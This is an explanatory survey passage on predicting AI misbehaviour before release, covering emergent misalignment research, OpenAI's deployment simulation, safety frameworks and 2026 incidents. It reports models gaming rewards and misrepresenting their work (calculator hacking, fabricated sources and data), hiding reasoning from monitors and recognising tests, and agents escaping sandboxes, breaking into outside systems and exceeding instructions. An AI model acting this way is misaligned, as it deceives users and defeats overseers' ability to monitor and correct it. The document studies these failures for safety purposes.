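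New uses cause the same difficulty even when users mean no harm. The system prompts in Jones and colleagues' experiment covered 21 fields, and a forecast based on them applies to more products of those kinds. It gives little information about products in other fields, or products built around a skill that earlier models lacked. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but queries from either source go out of date as people find new uses for the model.

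For that reason, Jones and colleagues also propose continuing to forecast after release. The developer would measure $p$ on a sample of incoming queries and refit the line as the highest scores change. A new kind of query could then raise the forecast before it produced any harmful answers, as long as the developer was already measuring the behaviour it leads to.

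## Simulating a release to find new misbehaviour

The forecasts in the previous section all concern behaviours that somebody has already decided to measure, but a new model may also misbehave in a way that nobody has described yet. Barez and colleagues point out that people design how a model learns but not what it learns. Reading the training data may therefore not reveal such faults, because a model sometimes learns something much broader than its examples.

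### Broad effects of narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. ("Emergent" here means that the misbehaviour goes beyond the training examples, not that it appears at a certain model size.)

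*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the team trained models on secure code. It also largely disappeared when the team presented the insecure code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses that the two insecure datasets have nearly identical text but imply different intentions. A filter for insecure code would flag both, although only one makes the model broadly malicious.

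According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. Later experiments produced it with other data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Advice with subtle errors, which reviewers are more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than advice that was obviously wrong.

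The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the data, the model and the test questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% after training on bad medical or sports advice and 35% after bad financial advice. For insecure code, *Position* (2026) cites only 4%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who tried the same data on a small model first would probably have seen nothing wrong.

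### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

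This suggests that the model already contains representations of unpleasant characters, and that training on bad answers makes it behave more like those characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such representations in open models to web text about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on that text did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small set of persona-related directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

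Li and colleagues dispute this account. In twelve combinations of models and datasets, they measured how close each test prompt was to the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. Prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. Misalignment also fell by 52.5% on average when they rewrote the data from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing its content.

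Training on harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. *Position* reports them at rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after training on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, similar to the 4% for insecure code. The simple theory that bad examples bring out a bad character does not easily explain this result, although the low rates may partly reflect noise in the automatic grading.

### Forecasts from the training data

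Most of these explanations came after somebody had seen the misbehaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forecaster could predict misbehaviour before training. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, such as flattery and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one of the models on one of the datasets will significantly increase one of the faults.

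They scored forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the data and gave a forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The team's own method reached 0.80 by combining four signals in a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{fault increases}) = \sigma(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3B + w_4b)$$

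Here $\alpha$ is how often the fault increased in other training runs, and $b$ is how often the target model already shows it. A language model inspects the dataset to estimate $\gamma$, how consistently the data pushes towards this fault, and $B$, the data's strongest push towards any fault on the list. The weights $w$ are learned from past runs. The regression relied much more on $B$ than on $\gamma$, which fits the finding that misalignment spreads beyond the subject of the training data.

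The team's method predicted modestly better than the base rate. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering 22% would have given a Brier score of about 0.17, where lower is better. The method scored 0.134. It covers only listed faults, which the team measured with multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. A new commercial model goes through far more training than that, so its developer still has to examine what the finished model does.

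Standard tests of the finished model can miss the problem too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained several models on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. The models appeared aligned on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions. They did so more often when insecure code made up a larger share of the mixture. To find such a fault, a tester needs prompts from the contexts in which people will use the model.

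### The five steps of deployment simulation

Developers with an existing product already have such prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations using a model it has not yet released.

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
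2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the automatic graders, and count how often each fault occurs. This count is the forecast of its prevalence, the share of replies in real use that will show the fault.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

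The forecast assumes that $r(X) \approx r(X \to Y)$, where $r(X)$ is the rate of a fault in real use of model $X$ and $r(X \to Y)$ is its rate when $X$ answers conversations taken from users of model $Y$. If the graders find $K$ cases in $N$ replies, the team estimates the rate as $(K + \frac{1}{2})/(N+1)$ instead of $K/N$, so that a fault with no cases in the sample doesn't get a forecast of exactly zero.

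The audit in the third step is the main difference from ordinary testing. The developer can choose the conversations without having a particular fault in mind, but the audit must still be able to detect a fault when one appears.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They first removed information that could identify users. The graders looked for 20 categories of fault. Eleven covered prohibited or unsafe content, such as hate and encouragement of self-harm, and the other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as lying about tool use.

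### Accuracy across the GPT-5 releases

The team compared the method with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which use real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In only 13 comparisons did a fault's real rate change by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these (92%), and the older tests in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where the tests had produced no unsafe answers from any model and so could not predict a change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16.

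The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of fault and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are always much more common than others. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, it is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates from GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues formally compared the two and found that the simulation was better on 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average.

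| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The formal comparison scored each forecast by how well it fitted the number of cases later found, so a large error on a common fault counted heavily. The simulation gained an advantage by correctly predicting a threefold rise in lying about tools, but lost all of it on fabricated facts, where it predicted a fall and the rate rose. Without the simulation's poor forecast for calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored nearly the same overall.

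Williams and colleagues found that, for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than assuming the old rate would continue. Warnings are most useful for these faults, but assuming no change is also bound to do badly on them. A developer doesn't know beforehand which faults will change. The simulation was more accurate for only 3 of the 9 faults that changed less, so relying on it would have produced some false warnings.

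The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and they did not significantly outperform either alternative. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The figures above use the April forecasts. After seeing the results, the team also corrected errors in both comparison forecasts. The final advantage over Challenging Prompts was barely significant ($p = 0.047$), and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation.

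### Calculator hacking

The last fault in the table first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user could therefore believe that an answer came from the web when the model had only done arithmetic. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training without doing what its developers intended.

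Nobody had listed calculator hacking as a fault before GPT-5.1. The team's automated audit later found it in a simulated release of that model. Replaying GPT-5 users' conversations was enough to reveal it, because the fault was in the new model's replies and didn't depend on users asking for anything new. If OpenAI had run the audit at the time, it could have learned of the problem before release.

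This was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so the audit can be judged on only one success. It was also the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, which made it easy to find. The audit may still miss rare or subtle misbehaviour.

Having the fault on the list did not guarantee a good forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own users. The ratio of forecast to real rate can then be split in two:

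$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{prompts}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

The prompt ratio compares the same model, in the same simulation, on users' conversations with the old model and with the new one. It differs from 1 if people used the two models differently. The environment ratio compares the simulation with real use on the new model's conversations, and differs from 1 if the simulation is unrealistic. The two errors can partly cancel. A simulation that doubles a fault's rate will look accurate if using prompts from the old model's conversations halves it.

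The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and real use. Without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since fixed.

There is some evidence of improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own users' conversations. This measures only the environment error, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.5 for complete forecasts. OpenAI also said it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The fifth step works only if a developer uses the same measurements to make a forecast and to check it.

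### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that models are less likely to take them for a test. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It can also grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a reinforcement learning run in which it rose from 2% in an early copy of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

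Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.
- A monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment. It found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations.
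- Another monitor looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how people will grade or oversee the model. The rate was 62% to 76% in alignment tests and 0.12% in real conversations.

On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The copy's nearly perfect detection of conventional tests is the least worrying result, because it relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The monitors' results matter more because they concern the answering model's own reasoning. In alignment tests, the monitors also judged more often that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions.

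A model could still recognise a test without writing that down. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, so a future model might notice that it did not write them.

### Simulated tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple. Replaying the work of an agent that writes software is harder, because the agent may take hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending network requests, and the results of those actions depend on systems that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because the model could leak data or damage files during the test.

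Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-5.5 was the new model, while GPT-5.4 had done the original work and also simulated the tools. To make the simulated responses realistic, the team gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

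They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence of realism, although a stronger judge might still notice differences. The simulated responses are also hardest to get right when the new model does something the old one never tried, which is when new misbehaviour is most likely.

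When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. Before deploying GPT-5.5 internally, OpenAI learned that it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

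The same document reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Graders use that reasoning to detect faults such as knowingly stating something false. Part of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning, though it may well be better behaved, as OpenAI concludes.

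### Public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company tested whether WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, could replace them. It had its models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The company could also use WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault, and these predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

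Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a correlation of 0.65 between rates measured with WildChat and rates in real use. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at similar rates in both, so outsiders with the same data could have found it. Hiding the model's reasoning from the graders, since most outsiders wouldn't have access to it, raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0.

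WildChat did much worse on faults connected with tools and long tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times those in other categories. They must have calculated this figure differently from the averages above, because errors that large would have pushed the average far above 4. It is still plausible that WildChat did worse on these faults, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages.

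### Faults outside the sample

A simulation can find only faults that occur in the conversations it replays. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues calculated the lowest rate at which their audit of 700,000 real conversations would be nearly certain to catch a new fault. They assumed that the audit notices any fault with at least ten cases, and that there are at most ten new kinds of fault. To keep the total chance of a miss below 5%, each fault may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

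$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] \le 0.005$$

The solution is $\theta \approx 0.00286\%$, or about one reply in 35,000. The audit found no new fault, which suggests that none was more common than that. But in a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate would still occur about 70,000 times a day. The assumption that ten cases are always enough is also untested. To estimate the rate of a known fault that is much rarer, developers need the methods in the previous section.

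The main study also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything that other companies build on OpenAI's models. If a company used a model to score job applicants, its prompts would not be in the sample. Codex appeared only in the separate trial on employees' tasks. Long agent tasks are an important gap because they allow serious failures. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face.

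New abilities are the hardest case. The prompt error was small between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but people could use those two models in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would cope with a sudden change in a model's abilities. Like the records that Clio analyses, the old conversations will contain few requests that only the new model can fulfil, and none of the messages that follow such work. For example, if a new model can run a company's accounts for a week without supervision, a pleased user might then give it access to the bank account.

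## Deciding what to do when forecasts are uncertain

Forecasts of a known skill can be off by months, estimates of how often a model gives a rare answer can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and nobody forecasts harms that haven't been listed. Developers still have to decide whether to train and release the next model. They mostly rely on four kinds of rule, each of which makes a different assumption about how fast a model's skills can improve.

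- A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. It allows a jump of any size, provided that somebody can name the dangerous skill and test for it before harm occurs.
- A test schedule repeats the tests after a set amount of time or training computation. It assumes that a skill can't go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.
- A safety margin triggers action while a model is still some distance below the threshold. It assumes that no jump is larger than the margin.
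- Staged release gives a model to a few users first and to more people later. It also allows a jump of any size, but it assumes that the danger grows with the number of users and that problems show up while there are still few of them.

Thresholds exclude many harms by design. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions, including that testers can measure it and that the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

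### A threshold twelve months away

Suppose that models will reach a dangerous level of skill in twelve months if progress stays on trend. Just after a round of tests, a new model arrives ahead of the trend, and progress then continues at its old pace. Let $D$ be the distance to the threshold, $J$ how far ahead of trend the new model is, $t$ the time until the next test and $r$ the time needed to prepare safeguards, all in months. The developer is ready in time only if

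$$D - J \ge t + r$$

Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend, with an interval that reached 13 months, so 7 and 13 are both realistic values of $J$.

| New model | Left on arrival | At a test six months later | At a test three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 12 months | 6 months left | 9 months left |
| 7 months ahead | 5 months | Crossed 1 month ago | 2 months left |
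| 13 months ahead | Already crossed | Crossed 7 months ago | Crossed 4 months ago |

If safeguards take two months to prepare, testing every three months is just enough for the model that is 7 months ahead. No testing schedule is enough for the model that is 13 months ahead, so the developer would have to test it before anyone used it or already have the safeguards in place.

By the same reasoning, the developer must start preparing when models are still $t + J + r$ months below the threshold to be safe. With tests every three months and two months of preparation, this margin is 12 months for a jump of 7 months and 18 months for a jump of 13. With the wider margin, however, the developer will have started 13 months earlier than necessary if no jump comes.

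Weak testing can also use up a margin. The lower token limit in AISI's cyber tests hid the equivalent of about 13 months of progress, so a developer who tests with a similarly low limit could believe a threshold is a year away when the model has already crossed it.

More frequent tests reduce only $t$. Testing copies of a model saved during training can also reduce the effect of $J$, because a large difference between two released models may have built up over weeks of training. But some simple skills appeared within 1% of a training run in the Pythia experiments, so even tests during training may give little warning.

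### Anthropic's move away from fixed numbers

Anthropic began with numerical rules. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In October 2024, it changed the testing schedule to every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months of improvements after pre-training.

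Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, growth by a factor of $k$ takes $12\ln k/\ln 9$ months, so a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months and a sixfold increase takes 9.8. A sixfold margin combined with a fourfold interval would leave a factor of 1.5, or about two months, for surprises and safeguards together, which is too little for a jump of 7 months.

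However, a schedule based on compute adjusts when progress speeds up, while a calendar schedule doesn't. If progress speeds up to 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes only 3.8 months, and the tests come twice as often. Testing at each fourfold step also catches a jump that comes from building a much larger model, but it misses a jump from better training methods unless the estimate of effective compute includes those methods.

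In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and left basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, out of some tests. In one field, it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In the 2024 version of the policy, it dropped the fixed margin and called for informal estimates instead.

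Uncertainty about the right margin is normally a reason to choose a larger one. But a precise number that nobody can justify may give false confidence, and teams with short deadlines may run worse tests. Anthropic lengthened its test interval, citing the effect of short deadlines on test quality.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, sets no compute interval for tests and no numerical margin. The company must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These deadlines apply to publishing the analysis, so the company may already be using the model internally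 by then.

The rewrite also weakened the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

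### Meeting a threshold by forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds can be met by a forecast alone. It concerns the automation of AI research. The company considers it met if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further. (The other route is a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost.)

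On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. In October, the company had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Benchmark scores are lagging indicators because the research behind a faster trend is finished by the time the trend is visible, so waiting for them would have delayed the decision further.

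For months, it had been hard to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw a private version, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is probably much smaller than the error in either estimate. A margin, such as starting preparations at 1.5, would have avoided that argument.

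Outsiders also can't check the forecast behind the November decision, because Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models confidential and the filing gives neither the expected acceleration nor a date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities as models scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models, so the company does not assume that progress will stay smooth.

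### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. If a model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified safeguards for it, the company must halt further development. OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment, and tests an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. It also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The framework treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, but sets no numerical margin.

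When OpenAI wrote this version, it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not do so. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber skill in its upcoming model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of new test results. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

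If a developer acts whenever it can't rule out a danger, its safety margin grows with its uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is a score of 100 and a model's estimated score is 80. If the standard error is 10, the upper 95% limit is 96 and the developer can continue, but if the standard error is 15, the limit is 105 and the developer has to act. A less precise test leads to more caution, which gives the developer a reason to improve the test. The rule works only if the developer reports the error honestly and includes the effect of weak elicitation.

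Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind still sets an alert threshold for its early-warning tests, to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The first version, from 2024, had aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the strongest forecasting requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their assumptions. They must also choose trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, and apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and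 safeguard failures. Companies choose the size of the margin themselves, so two of them could comply with very different margins.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices align with the Code and with California's law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the company's own Preparedness Framework. Outside rules can therefore lead a developer to consider more harms.

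### Harm before release

Most of these rules treat release as the main moment of danger. Several incidents in 2026 happened before release, while developers or evaluators were testing models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

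The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes another case in which a model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The model was Claude Mythos 5, and AISI, which ran the test, later reported that no harm had resulted.

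These cases complicate the advice to test more often and try harder to elicit capabilities. To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time. If the test environment fails to contain the model, these choices make the accident worse. Developers therefore need safeguards for the tests themselves, including the first, when they know least about the model.

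In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, all found during training or evaluation. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes several of them. An unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. An agent used code to calculate an answer, then uploaded a file to the public internet without asking so that it would have an online source to cite. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol told itself to invent missing data. In the last two cases, as in GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, the model made its work look better supported than it was.

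At the same time, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases. An analyst quoted by ABC News called it a step in the right direction but pointed out that the process is still internal and voluntary. The six cases don't show how common this behaviour is, because the company decides what to look for and what to publish.

### Reviews before internal use

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a new 24-hour review that Anthropic ran before letting Mythos Preview work widely inside the company. The review focused on alignment, meaning whether the model would behave as intended. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use. Early versions got out of a restricted environment and publicised how they had done it, posted internal code publicly, and shut down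 more computing jobs than a user had asked them to.

A 24-hour review is too short to observe some kinds of failure. If 100 copies of a model worked the whole time, they would do 2,400 hours of work, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours would have a 21% chance of appearing. A failure that takes two days to develop could not appear at all. The review is even less reliable because models can suspect that they are being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

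Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The Mythos Preview case partly supports this conclusion. Monitoring found faults that the review had missed, and nearly all the severe incidents involved versions earlier than the one outside organisations received. But by then the model had already acted on real systems. Internal use is also a stage of deployment, and it can be dangerous because the model may have access to the company's code and to the training of its successors.

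After the Hugging Face break-in and the first results for Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company studied smaller ones. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as Sol. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

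The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This can limit the damage from an attack that takes days but would be too slow for one that succeeds within an hour.

By the end of September, OpenAI wanted to move the main decision earlier still. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of rigour is difficult because new levels of capability bring complexity. A developer would have to make the argument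 before the model acquired the skills in question, so it would depend heavily on the forecasts described in earlier sections.

### Slowing development

Some people conclude that development should slow down until safety work and forecasting catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The legislation he proposes would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new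 advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

A pause in releases does not by itself slow research, and Anthropic seems to recognise this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a company roadmap under which policies on releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research.

In the earlier example, if the model that is 7 months ahead leaves 5 months of progress before the threshold, halving the pace gives the developer 10 calendar months to prepare. Slowing down doesn't help with the model that is 13 months ahead, because it crosses the threshold in one step. To prevent that, developers would have to take smaller steps, for instance by limiting how much computation each new run adds and testing between runs. OpenAI followed this approach when it decided to hold its largest run while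 studying smaller ones.

Voluntary slowing depends on trust in the companies, which many people lack. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the risks that Anthropic is taking. There is also no agreement on how accurate forecasts must be before development speeds up again. A workable rule would have to set a threshold, such as predicting the cyber skill of five successive models to within three months, but slower development would delay those five results.

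### Monitoring, correction and resilience

Others think better prediction is the wrong goal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer policies that help under many forecasts because experts disagree deeply about future risks. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies could make society more fragile by creating single points of failure.

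Resilience doesn't require anyone to know which model will cause a problem. A hospital with secure software and good backups is safer from attacks involving any model, including one that a careless developer releases without testing. Monitoring and correction can also deal with harms that no threshold covers. If a recruitment tool turns out to be biased, its operator can withdraw it, and a court or regulator can order compensation.

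However, correction works only if people notice the harm, and users often gave a thumbs-up to the conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs. Correction also has to come in time, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and no repair would undo a pandemic. For harms like these, the case for safety margins and restricting access before release is much stronger, even if the margin is partly a guess.

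The two approaches can support each other. Project Glasswing, for example, delayed wider access to Mythos Preview, which gave more time to build resilience. Cheng and colleagues expected similar models to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. That is long enough for a browser maker that can send out repairs automatically, but a water company that replaces its control systems every ten years would still be exposed.
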